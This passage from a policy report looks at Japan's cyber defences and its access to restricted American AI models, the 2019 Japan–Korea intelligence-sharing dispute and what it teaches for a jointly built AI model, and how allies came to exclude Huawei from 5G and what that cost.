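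Japan's constitution also forbids the state from violating "the secrecy of any means of communication", a response to police surveillance before 1945. Japanese governments long took this to rule out routinely inspecting internet traffic for signs of attack, so Japan depended heavily on what victims and allies reported.

Japan also had too few cyber specialists. The Post reported in 2023 that Japan planned to quadruple its military cyber force to 4,000, which implies it had only about 1,000 people to protect a large military from some of the world's most active hackers.

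Contractors were another weak point. In January 2020 Mitsubishi Electric, a major defence supplier, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Of the roughly 20,000 files that might have leaked, the defence ministry later identified 59 whose loss could affect national security. An AI model on a well-guarded ministry network would still be at risk if the company maintaining the network's computers were as vulnerable as Mitsubishi Electric.

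### What Japan has changed

Parliament passed two cyber defence laws on 16 May 2025. They are coming into force in stages, which Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- In July 2025 the government reorganised its central cybersecurity bodies. A new National Cybersecurity Office replaced the old centre and has more authority over ministries.
- In April 2026 an independent commission began overseeing the most sensitive powers.
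- On 1 October 2026 operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, had to start reporting serious incidents. The police and armed forces also gained the power to break into attackers' computers and disable them.
- By 23 November 2027 the government will be able to collect and analyse communications data.

To respect the constitution, the law limits the analysis to technical details such as internet addresses and excludes what people write to one another. *Anthropic AI模型「Claude Mythos」現蹤 日本網路防禦策略轉向* (吳, 2026) reports an interview with Adam Dobell, who handles government relations in the region for the American security company Zscaler. He argues that these clear legal limits are a strength because they will help Japan keep public trust over the long term.

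The law covers traffic between Japan and other countries, and foreign traffic that passes through Japan, but not traffic between two computers inside Japan. This gap matters because a patient spy can take over a computer in Japan and attack from there. Recorded Future cites official figures that 99.4% of the attack traffic observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, but most such traffic is crude automated probing. According to *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026), the government and ruling parties began serious discussions in November about extending the law to domestic traffic.

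A wave of break-ins prompted those discussions. *Double Trouble* (2026) puts the losses at about 260 million personal records in half a year. That is more than twice Japan's population because many people's data leaked more than once. The victims included government agencies as well as companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). In its emergency response, the government acknowledged that basic security had been inadequate in many cases (*Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches*, 2026). These failures are weak evidence about the security of classified networks, but the companies that serve those networks hire from the same small pool of specialists.

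The new laws would have helped only a little with the 2020 breach. The reporting duty applies to infrastructure operators, and even if it covered ministries, they couldn't report intrusions they hadn't noticed. Monitoring foreign traffic might have revealed files leaving for a server abroad, but that power may still be almost a year away. The defence ministry's own changes are more relevant. It set up a cyber command that watches its networks around the clock, began to analyse risks continuously, and planned in 2023 to spend about $7 billion on cybersecurity over five years. It also adopted a stricter security standard for contractors, based on an American one. The ministry aims to have its 4,000 specialists by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, but training them to detect intrusions by a Chinese intelligence service will take longer than hiring them.

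Japan is also reforming its intelligence agencies. The coalition agreement that brought Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to power in October 2025 promised a national intelligence bureau in 2026, a foreign intelligence service by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, and new laws against espionage. A stronger central bureau could help Japan respond faster to a warning like Nakasone's. The espionage laws would help more against spies like Philby or Delisle than against hackers working from China.

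American officials now sound positive in public. After talks in Washington at the end of June 2026, the two governments promised to use AI and secure cloud systems "to deepen information-sharing and interoperability" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *The 11th Japan-U.S. Cyber Dialogue*, 2026). Their joint statement includes no assessment of whether Japan's defence networks are now safe, and diplomats would be unlikely to publish a negative one.

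### Japan's access to restricted American models

Japan gained access to some restricted models in 2026 despite doubts about its networks. On 12 May officials from Japan's three largest banks met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, during his visit to Tokyo. The American side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them Anthropic's Mythos, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Later that month OpenAI agreed, in coordination with the US government, to give certain Japanese financial institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

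On 2 June Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including the Japanese government and some banks (Asia News Network, *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*, 2026). Katayama told reporters that the decision had been difficult for Washington, which had to consider classified information, defence and the position of the Five Eyes (Financial Services Agency transcript). Less than two weeks later, the American order that shut out European users suspended Japan's access too. Katayama said on 16 June that Tokyo had received no precise official explanation (Financial Services Agency). When Washington began to relax the order in late June, it first let Anthropic supply "trusted" organisations in the United States (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026).

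Japan used these models through hosted access and didn't hold the weights, so hackers in a Japanese network couldn't have stolen them. That may be why the Treasury could approve the arrangement in about three weeks, when the Pentagon might have debated it for years. The arrangement still depended partly on Japanese security, because a model that searches a bank's software for flaws produces a list of ways to break in, and a hacker could use that list before the bank fixed the flaws.

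Japan also worried about the suppliers. Katayama said on 24 June that the financial sector had been very concerned about sending source code abroad. Google was offering CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. She was pleased that Google could run it from data centres in Japan and promised not to store customers' data or train on it (Financial Services Agency).

### The United States has large breaches too

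The United States also has a poor record of protecting its own networks. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Many had applied for security clearances, so the hackers got the vetting files of people with access to American secrets. Someone also obtained the NSA's hacking tools and began publishing them in 2016.

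In 2020, the year the NSA found Chinese hackers in Japan's networks, Russian spies were inside several American agencies. They had hidden malicious code in a software update from the company SolarWinds. The NSA missed the breach, which the private security firm FireEye discovered after the spies broke into its own systems. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The following year, American officials found that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest US phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

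The American record is better in two respects. Most of these break-ins affected unclassified systems, while the breach in Japan reportedly reached classified ones. American agencies also investigated most of them quickly and in public, whereas Japan apparently let foreign hackers stay in its defence networks for months after a warning. But the NSA's tools were top secret, and Snowden took more classified material from a single American site than anyone is known to have taken from Japan. An American defence official conceded to the Post that Washington couldn't hold Japan to a standard "that we ourselves can't possibly meet".

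### Does better security earn more trust?

Japan's experience suggests that weak security partly explains Washington's hesitation. Samuels describes American officials telling Japan that it received less intelligence because it leaked, and would receive more if it improved its security. Washington later asked Japan to fix specific weaknesses and offered to help. It also sent senior officials to Tokyo twice in about a year, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted an excuse to withhold secrets.

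But the United States had more power to respond to the other's failures, because it produces most of the secrets in the relationship. It could threaten to share less after a Japanese breach, while Japan could make no comparable threat after SolarWinds. Japan's strategic value protected it, however, because American forces would probably need Japanese bases in a war over Taiwan and can't fight alongside an ally without sharing information with it. The same defence official told the Post that the United States would share information with Japan in the end.

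That value would help Japan less if it asked for model weights. Commanders need to share plans with the forces beside them, but Washington doesn't need to send weights to Tokyo if Japanese officials can use the model on American computers. One poorly defended site can expose the weights for everyone, so Washington would have a strong reason to refuse until it could check Japan's networks for itself. In a partnership of middle powers, no member could set the security rules and exempt itself from them. Japan might find it easier to admit inspectors if it could inspect the other members in return.

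## What did the 2019 Japan–Korea intelligence dispute show?

Japan and South Korea, two of the middle powers that might build a frontier model together, already have a treaty on protecting each other's military secrets. In 2019 it came within six hours of lapsing because of a dispute over wartime labour and chip-making chemicals. It survived with American help. But the treaty was written for intelligence reports, and several of its terms would work badly for a jointly built model.

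### What the two countries agreed

Japan and South Korea nearly signed the treaty, the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), in June 2012. South Korea's cabinet had approved it without telling the public, and the opposition protested when the news got out. Seoul called off the signing less than an hour before its scheduled start. Many Koreans disliked the idea of any military deal with Japan, which had ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945.

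Japan and South Korea finally signed an intelligence-sharing agreement, brokered by the Obama administration, on 23 November 2016 (WGBH, 2019). South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, had a 5% approval rating and was about to face impeachment. Sangbo Park, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, suggested that she may have been thinking of her legacy, since a progressive successor was unlikely to reach any agreement with Japan. Korean critics complained that Japan would gain South Korea's knowledge of North Korea and give too little in return.

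The pact's 21 articles, in the English text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, set rules for protecting whatever the two governments exchange, but don't oblige either one to share anything. A newer agreement between Canada and Japan, published by the Government of Canada (2026), expressly rules out any such obligation. The Japan–Korea pact covers information classified up to Secret, but not Top Secret. Its definition of military information includes electronic material and technology, so the pact could in principle cover a military AI model that one government had classified.

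The recipient takes on these duties:

- It may not pass the information to a third country, or use it for a new purpose, without the supplier's written approval.
- It must protect the information about as well as the supplier does, and make only the copies it needs.
- It must report any actual or possible loss immediately, investigate, and send the supplier the results.
- It must let the supplier's security officials visit and see how it protects the information, at places both sides have agreed.
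- It must return or destroy the information once it no longer needs it for the original purpose.

The pact runs for one year at a time and renews automatically unless either side gives 90 days' written notice. If it ends, both sides must keep protecting the information they have received. They don't have to return or destroy it at that point, because that duty depends on the purpose for which the information was shared, not on whether the treaty is in force. The two sides can settle disputes only by talking to each other.

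### From a court ruling to a notice of termination

On 30 October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate four Koreans who had worked for it as forced labourers during the Second World War. It ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries a month later. In *Regarding the Decision by the Supreme Court of the Republic of Korea*, Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono (2018), objected on the basis of a 1965 agreement that Tokyo regards as having settled all such claims. Japan had provided $500 million in grants and loans under that agreement.

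Japan's trade ministry announced new export controls on 1 July 2019. From 4 July, Japanese companies needed an individual licence to send South Korea hydrogen fluoride, resist or fluorinated polyimide, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chipmakers etch and clean silicon with hydrogen fluoride, and use resist, a light-sensitive coating, to print circuit patterns. Fluorinated polyimide goes mainly into displays. On 2 August, Japan's cabinet decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners, effective 28 August, according to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). South Korea removed Japan from its own list that month.

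The pact's renewal deadline made matters worse. The pact would renew for another year unless Seoul gave notice by midnight on 24 August (Asia News Network, *South Korea pulls out of intel-sharing pact amid spat with Japan*, 2019), so Seoul had to decide within weeks of losing its trusted status. On 22 August it announced that it would end the pact, and Kono summoned the South Korean ambassador that night.

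American officials criticised the decision so openly that South Korea's vice foreign minister asked the US ambassador to stop the public complaints, according to The Korea Post's *U.S. defense leaders express disappointment at S. Korea-Japan row*. In mid-November the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned in Seoul that only North Korea and China would benefit if the pact expired (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019). DW's *US ramps up pressure on reluctant South Korean ally* (2019) reports that the United States was also demanding that South Korea pay much more towards the cost of American troops, which probably made South Korea less receptive to its advice.

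On 22 November, six hours before the pact would have expired, South Korea suspended its notice to end the pact. It claimed the right to revive the notice at any time and paused a complaint against Japan at the World Trade Organization (The Korea Times, 2019). Japan's trade ministry agreed to resume talks on the export controls, according to the Canadian news site paNOW.

The treaty has no procedure for suspending a notice, so the pact's legal status was uncertain for more than three years. In March 2023 Japan lifted the controls on the three materials, just before a summit between President Yoon Suk-yeol and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Asia Economy's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'* reports that Seoul withdrew both the original notice and the suspension on 21 March.

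### Each government's reasons

Japan's trade ministry had justified the controls by claiming that trust with South Korea had been "significantly harmed", in a statement carried by BSS, Bangladesh's state news agency. A South Korean presidential official argued in response that South Korea couldn't cooperate with Japan on security if Japan didn't trust it with chemicals (The Korea Times (2019)).

Kono replied that export controls and the pact were "of totally different nature" (Kono, *Regarding the Decision by the Government of the Republic of Korea*, 2019). He called the forced-labour ruling the most important dispute between the two countries (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Foreign Minister Taro Kono*, 2019).

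Japan's position is hard to accept in full, because Japan had presented the controls as a matter of security and trust. But Seoul chose a response that would hurt its own forces. Its foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, conceded to parliament that China and North Korea might gain the most from the pact's end. Seoul may have been hoping mainly to get Washington to pressure Tokyo, in which case threatening to end the pact was more useful than ending it.

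### How much intelligence was at stake

The two countries first exchanged information under the pact in December 2016, on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes (The Japan Times (2016)). They could also share information through the United States. Under the Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement (TISA) of December 2014, South Korea's defence ministry can give information to the Pentagon, which passes it to Japan's defence ministry, and Japan can send information to South Korea the same way.

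Yang Nak-gyu, a military reporter at Asia Economy, obtained counts of the exchanges. The rates in the last two columns follow from them.

| Route and period | Exchanges | Per month | Per North Korean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISA, December 2014 to November 2016 | 17 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| GSOMIA, November 2016 to October 2019 | 29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| GSOMIA, May to November 2022 | 11 | 1.7 | About 0.5 |

In 2022, the two countries exchanged information under the pact about twice as often as before the crisis, but North Korea tested so many weapons that the exchanges covered a smaller share of the tests. Yang concluded that the two countries were using the pact less.

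Before the crisis, Japan and Korea shared intelligence directly less than once a month, hardly more often than they had through Washington. The main advantage of direct sharing was speed, since information passed through the Pentagon couldn't be shared in real time. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure their value, and Esper argued that the pact would matter most in a war.

Geography gives both countries a reason to share intelligence. South Korean radar can track a North Korean missile as it rises but has trouble seeing where it lands, while Japan sees the landing better than the launch (Yang, in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*). In October 2019 Japan announced that North Korea had fired two missiles, then corrected the number to one, which had been South Korea's count from the start, according to The Korea Times' *US steps up pressure to restore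 GSOMIA* (2019). Japanese politicians took the mistake as a warning about losing the pact, even though the pact was still in force that month and hadn't prevented it.

Since December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea have shared missile-warning data in real time through American systems that connect the Korean and Japanese ones. This made the direct pact between Japan and South Korea less necessary for warnings and made both countries more dependent on the United States.

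### Why the pact survived

American pressure probably helped, but it had been building for three months without changing Seoul's position. South Korea changed course only when Japan agreed to talk about trade, which gave President Moon Jae-in something to show voters. The 90-day notice period also helped by giving the governments time to find a compromise. A longer agreement term might have avoided the crisis, because no renewal date would have fallen during the dispute.

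The pact stayed in force but worked less well in practice. In August 2020, Seoul repeated that it could end the pact at any time (Asia Economy's *US State Department*). According to The Japan Times (2022), Moon's government neglected it, and in June 2022 Yoon's foreign minister was still calling for more regular use. Keeping the treaty was still worthwhile. CSIS's *The Meaning of GSOMIA Termination* had warned that Korean politics would make it hard to rebuild, and because it remained in place, Seoul could restore it in 2023 just by withdrawing two diplomatic notes.

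If a similar dispute threatened a middle-power AI project, the United States might not step in to save it. Washington wanted to save GSOMIA because it needs Japan and South Korea to work together against North Korea. It would have less reason to save a project meant to reduce its members' dependence on American AI. The dispute could also disrupt the project's chip supply, since South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips and Japan has already restricted exports of materials they use to make it.

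### Relations in late 2026

Relations are now much warmer. President Lee Jae Myung and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi held their fourth summit on 17 November 2026, and Lee cited a survey showing record goodwill between the two peoples (The Korea Herald's *Lee, Takaichi hold summit amid record goodwill* (2026)). They plan to meet again in Japan in January, according to The Korea Times' *Japan to host South Korean president in January* (2026). Lee is a progressive, so Sangbo Park's 2016 prediction looks too pessimistic.

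In June 2026 Shinjiro Koizumi became the first Japanese defence minister in 11 years to visit Seoul for bilateral talks. *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI, maritime search* (Park, 2026) reports that he and his South Korean counterpart agreed to continue discussing cooperation on AI. Earlier that month, the two countries' forces had held their first joint search-and-rescue exercise in nine years.

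Old disputes still interfere with defence cooperation between the two countries. In November 2025 Japan refused to refuel South Korean display aircraft because they had trained near Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims. A pact on sharing military supplies, which also failed in 2012, remains unsigned. Lee has acknowledged a practical need for it but thinks Koreans would find it hard to accept emotionally. In September 2026 Koizumi missed a defence forum in Seoul after his visit to a wartime shrine drew criticism there, but his deputy attended (The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026)). Unlike the 2019 dispute, none of these has spread to GSOMIA.

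### What happens to a joint model when a member leaves?

A member that left a joint AI project with a copy of the weights would keep most of the benefit, unlike a state that quits an intelligence pact. Suppose five countries evenly split the $6.6 billion that the 2025 Blueprint projects for the leading training run of 2028. A country that quit the day after training finished would have the whole model for $1.32 billion. Its researchers would also know how the team had trained the model, and the country would owe nothing towards the next one.

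Hosted access would solve this, but a member that left would have nothing to show for the $1.32 billion it had paid, and whoever ran the computers could threaten to cut off any member. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms unless they were promised a refund.

GSOMIA's rules are also written for secrets with a single supplier, who approves their release and can take them back. A jointly trained model has several suppliers, including any member that later leaves. An agreement to share such a model would need to specify in advance whether the remaining members need a former member's approval to admit a new one.

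The table compares GSOMIA's terms with ones that might suit a joint model.

| Issue | GSOMIA | A joint AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One year, with automatic renewal | At least until the current model is finished and tested |
| Notice | 90 days | Perhaps a year, but the leaver loses access to the weights on the first day |
| Change of mind | No procedure | The leaver may withdraw its notice until a fixed date |
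| Copies | Return or destroy them once the purpose has ended | Destroy them on exit, with inspectors present, including fine-tuned and distilled versions |
| Know-how | Protect it indefinitely | Keep recent methods secret for a fixed period |
| Third countries | The supplier must approve | The remaining members decide, and the leaver may not share the model |
| Inspections | Visits at agreed places | Inspectors may visit the leaver's former sites for several years |
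| Money and chips | No terms | A refund formula, and a right for the others to buy or move shared chips |
| Disputes | Consultation only | Binding arbitration over copies and money |

A notice period is riskier for a shared AI model than for shared intelligence reports. During the three months of notice in 2019, neither country could take anything that the other hadn't chosen to send. A country leaving an AI project might have the weights on its own machines and a strong motive to copy them, so its access should end as soon as it gives notice. But a government that knew this could copy the weights before giving notice. The project would therefore need to log every copy and limit outgoing data from the start, as the SL5 draft proposes, instead of relying on checks when a country leaves.

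Inspectors can watch a country destroy the copies they know about, but they can't prove that no others exist. A treaty also can't make researchers forget what they learned. A fixed secrecy period for know-how would be easier to respect than permanent secrecy, and most of the methods would probably be out of date after about two years.

The remaining members could credibly threaten to withhold the next model only if they could build it without the country that left. The threat would not be credible if that country hosted the main data centre or employed most of the senior researchers. The founders should therefore spread the chips and key staff across member countries so that the project could continue if any one member left.

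## How did allies come to exclude Huawei from 5G, and at what cost?

Governments that build AI facilities together have to agree on whose equipment goes into them. Allies faced a similar decision over 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest telecoms equipment makers, sold good 5G equipment, often for less than its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. Other allies followed over the next six years, some only partly, but Spain and South Korea still let their operators use its equipment.

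### The argument about future orders

A mobile network has a core of central computers, which identify users and route their traffic, and an access network of base stations, which connect to phones. Someone who controls the software in either part could copy traffic or shut down service. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so governments feared that Beijing could order Huawei to do either. Encryption protects much of the traffic from spying, but it can't prevent a shutdown.

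Inspecting the equipment before installation doesn't solve the problem, because the supplier keeps sending new software to fix faults and add functions for as long as the equipment is in use. Inspecting one version doesn't show that the next is safe, and a government can't safely refuse updates because old software has known flaws.

Huawei denies ever building a backdoor, a hidden way into its equipment, and nobody has publicly proved that it has. The most serious public allegation came from Bloomberg in 2021. Former officials told its reporters that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012, and that the code copied communications, sent them to China and then deleted itself. Huawei rejected the story, which relies largely on unnamed sources. If it is true, the spies used a software update, which a one-time inspection would miss, and they may have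 worked through individual technicians without the company's knowledge.

Governments could exclude a supplier without proving any of this. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024) lists what German officials examined: whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer, whether it has taken part in activities that harm German or allied security, and whether using its parts fits German, EU and NATO security goals. A company with a clean record could still fail this test. The test is reasonable for equipment that may stay in place for ten years, but governments can apply it to the same facts and reach different answers.

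### What Britain's evaluation centre found

Britain tried harder than any other ally to settle the matter by inspection. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Annual Report 2018*, 2018), but its staff held British security clearances and British officials led the board that supervised it. Huawei gave the staff its source code, and they searched it for flaws.

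The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes Huawei base-station software that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a free encryption library. Some versions had publicly known flaws, and engineers would have had to find and repair every copy. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) also couldn't confirm that Huawei had built the software running in British networks from the source code the centre examined.

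The board blamed the defects on poor engineering. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. Guo Ping, then a rotating chairman of Huawei, claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors (Huawei (2019)). The report couldn't have confirmed this, because inspectors who can't match the source code to the running software can't rule out a hidden addition. Careless code also makes a backdoor less necessary, because spies and criminals can exploit ordinary flaws that the supplier can honestly call mistakes.

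According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Huawei's updates to its fixed broadband equipment repaired critical flaws but introduced another major one. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. IT World Canada pointed out that the board, as usual, did not consider whether Chinese law exposed Huawei to government pressure. The board's reports therefore provided strong evidence about Huawei's engineering but almost no evidence about Beijing's intentions, which worried other governments more.

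### How seven governments decided

| Government | Main decision | What it restricts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018 | 5G suppliers that may have to obey a foreign government | Exclusion continues |
| Japan | December 2018 | Government purchases with supply-chain risks | Also reviews equipment for essential services |
| United States | 2018 to 2020 | Federal purchases, then Huawei's supply of technology and chips | Pays small operators to replace Chinese equipment |
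| Britain | January and July 2020 | A capped role in 5G, then a full 5G ban | Removal due by the end of 2027 |
| Canada | May 2022 | 5G and 4G equipment | 5G deadline passed in 2024; 4G removal due by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | July 2024 | Parts of the 5G core, then some management software | Core deadline is the end of December 2026 |
| South Korea | No general ban | Operators choose | Mixed networks |

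Australia's guidance warned operators against suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming Huawei. Australian officials argued that 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core and closer to the masts, so confining a risky supplier to the edge of the network wouldn't make it safe. Britain had access to much the same intelligence through the Five Eyes, but decided in January 2020 that it could make Huawei safe this way.

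Japan also avoided naming Huawei. Its ministries agreed that from April 2019 they would weigh supply-chain risk as well as price when buying equipment. The rule covered only government purchases, but the communications ministry told companies seeking 5G frequencies to take account of it, and the main operators excluded Huawei. Since May 2024, providers of essential services have also had to submit important equipment for review before installing it. The 2019 rule caused little disruption because operators had not yet built their 5G networks and Japan had its own equipment makers, NEC and Fujitsu.

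Canada waited much longer, mostly for diplomatic reasons. In December 2018 its police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. China freed them in September 2021, and Canada announced its ban eight months later. By then the large operators had already chosen other suppliers for 5G. A bill to give the government firm legal powers over telecoms equipment failed when parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the government introduced a new version that June.

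In South Korea, LG Uplus used Huawei base stations around Seoul, while its two larger competitors bought from Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia. American officials publicly urged LG Uplus to change supplier, but the government left the choice to the company. The government had good reason to avoid another dispute with China, which had punished South Korean businesses a few years earlier after Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system.

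In 2023, Germany's interior ministry proposed that operators remove Chinese components from their core networks and, according to a paper from the Bundestag, cut the Chinese share of their access networks to 25%. Reuters' *Germany weighs curbs on Huawei* reported that operators warned of disruption and lawsuits. The contracts that the ministry signed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica in July 2024 left out the 25% limit. They require the operators to remove critical Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026. In the rest of the network, the operators must replace critical functions of the management software from Huawei and ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival, by the end of 2029, but they can keep most of the antennas.

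That compromise is already under strain. In June 2026 the German railway's radio system failed, stopping trains nationwide. Although the cause was a maintenance error, WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026) reports that experts responded by calling for the rapid removal of Chinese network equipment. The telecoms regulator now plans to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. This would largely exclude Huawei and ZTE from the access network, according to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which relies on other German news reports. All the operators call the plan disproportionate, and the regulator has set no date for a final version.

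German law has become weaker on software updates, which inspectors find the hardest part of the problem. The Bundesregierung (2026), Germany's federal government, told parliament in March that operators once had to notify the interior ministry before using new critical components, which sometimes included software updates. The law that replaced this rule doesn't require notification. The government also refused to say, even in a classified answer, whether Huawei equipment had been involved in any security incidents, because that might expose its intelligence services' methods. Germany's allies may know more, but German voters and the operators paying for new equipment largely have to trust the government's judgment of the danger.

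### Why Britain changed its mind in six months

The United States had threatened its allies' access to intelligence well before Britain's first decision. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that Washington would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. The next month Richard Grenell, the American ambassador in Berlin, wrote to the German economy minister that cooperation might suffer.

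On 28 January 2020, Britain defied the US threat to reduce intelligence sharing by allowing Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. It classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, barred it from the core and other sensitive places, and capped its share of the access network at 35%. PoliticsHome's *Government u-turn on Huawei to cost £2bn and delay 5G rollout* describes both this decision and its reversal. There is no public evidence that Washington reduced intelligence sharing with Britain in response. Germany also kept Huawei in its core for years without visibly losing access to US intelligence. Carrying out the threat would have hurt the United States too, since Britain and Germany supply it with intelligence and host its forces.

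American chip sanctions had a much clearer effect. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The department repeatedly extended a temporary licence for some dealings, according to International Trade Compliance Update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it could manage the security consequences of the listing, and in a January 2020 analysis it still judged that Britain could contain the risk from Huawei's access equipment.

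On 15 May 2020 Washington extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools or software. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* describes how the rule applied to companies anywhere in the world. Huawei designed many of its own chips but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and TSMC used American tools. Huawei would have to redesign products around other parts, and the Banbury centre's ten years of experience would be less useful for judging the new designs. Britain's revised technical advice of 14 July, NCSC (2020), cites the American rule as the reason for the change. Washington had produced no new evidence that Huawei spied.

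The new rule explains why Britain banned purchases of new equipment from the end of 2020, but it doesn't fully explain why operators also had to remove equipment they already owned, which contained the old chips. In the House of Commons debate *UK Telecommunications* (2020), Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave a political reason, which was that MPs had wanted a commitment to take Huawei out of 5G altogether. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had voted against their own government on the issue, and anger at China over Hong Kong and the pandemic had grown since. Ministers needed the rebels' votes to pass their telecoms security bill.

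The threat to limit intelligence sharing over Huawei has continued beyond the 5G dispute. In July 2025 the chairmen of the two congressional intelligence committees asked for a review of American intelligence sharing with Spain, which had hired Huawei to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. Spain has nevertheless decided to keep Chinese suppliers in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

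### What exclusion cost

Dowden told MPs that January's cap had already cost up to £1 billion and delayed British 5G by a year. The ban on new purchases would add up to £500 million and another year, and removal would add hundreds of millions more. He put the total at up to £2 billion and two to three years. In a ministerial answer, the government refused to publish its calculations because they contained commercially sensitive information (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Much of that information presumably came from operators, which had an incentive to make a ban look expensive. Vodafone had warned MPs of costs in the billions. BT put the cost of the January cap at £500 million over five years, and after the July ban it still expected to stay within that figure.

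European estimates differ even more. In 2019 the GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators whose members include Huawei, calculated that excluding Chinese suppliers would cost Europe €55 billion and delay 5G by 18 months. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long criticised Huawei, put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment at about $3.5 billion. The estimates differ partly because the GSMA included higher prices from reduced competition, while Strand counted only the equipment and assumed that operators would soon have replaced much of it anyway.

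Prices matter because operators had few alternatives to Huawei. Early 5G networks also relied on existing 4G networks, and equipment from the same maker worked together most easily. An operator that rejected Huawei for 5G might therefore have to replace its Huawei 4G equipment early.

In September 2026, the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that proposed EU rules could cost up to €40 billion (Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026)). That is about €89 per person in the EU, compared with about £30 per person in Britain's estimate. The EU rules would also cover fixed and satellite networks, so the operators aren't necessarily exaggerating, but they would pay the costs and are lobbying for a gentler law. In October, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily repeated their warning in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine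 Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Germany's government could not offer an independent figure for its own ban, telling parliament in March that it had no information about the costs to operators.

The United States has the firmest cost figure because its government is reimbursing operators. The Federal Communications Commission approved about $4.98 billion in costs for small operators to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest until December 2024. Operators that expect reimbursement may overstate their costs, but the commission checked their applications. Many of these operators served remote areas where Huawei's low prices had made coverage affordable.

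### The EU's attempt at a common list

Since January 2020 the EU has had a "toolbox" of recommended 5G security measures, which member states could apply as strictly as they liked. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act. The draft builds on the toolbox and extends it to other kinds of technology, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*.

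Under the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2, the European Commission or at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment. The Commission could designate countries as cybersecurity risks and then list suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months from the list's publication to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, while the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks would come later (Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*). The worst violations of the supply-chain rules could bring fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

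China objected to the EU's proposed laws at the World Trade Organization in June and asked the EU to delete or rewrite the sections on risky countries and suppliers, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). A European Parliament text would cut the deadline for removing risky suppliers to two years, while Spain wanted four (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*, 2026). EU governments have proposed a flexible deadline that depends on the risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

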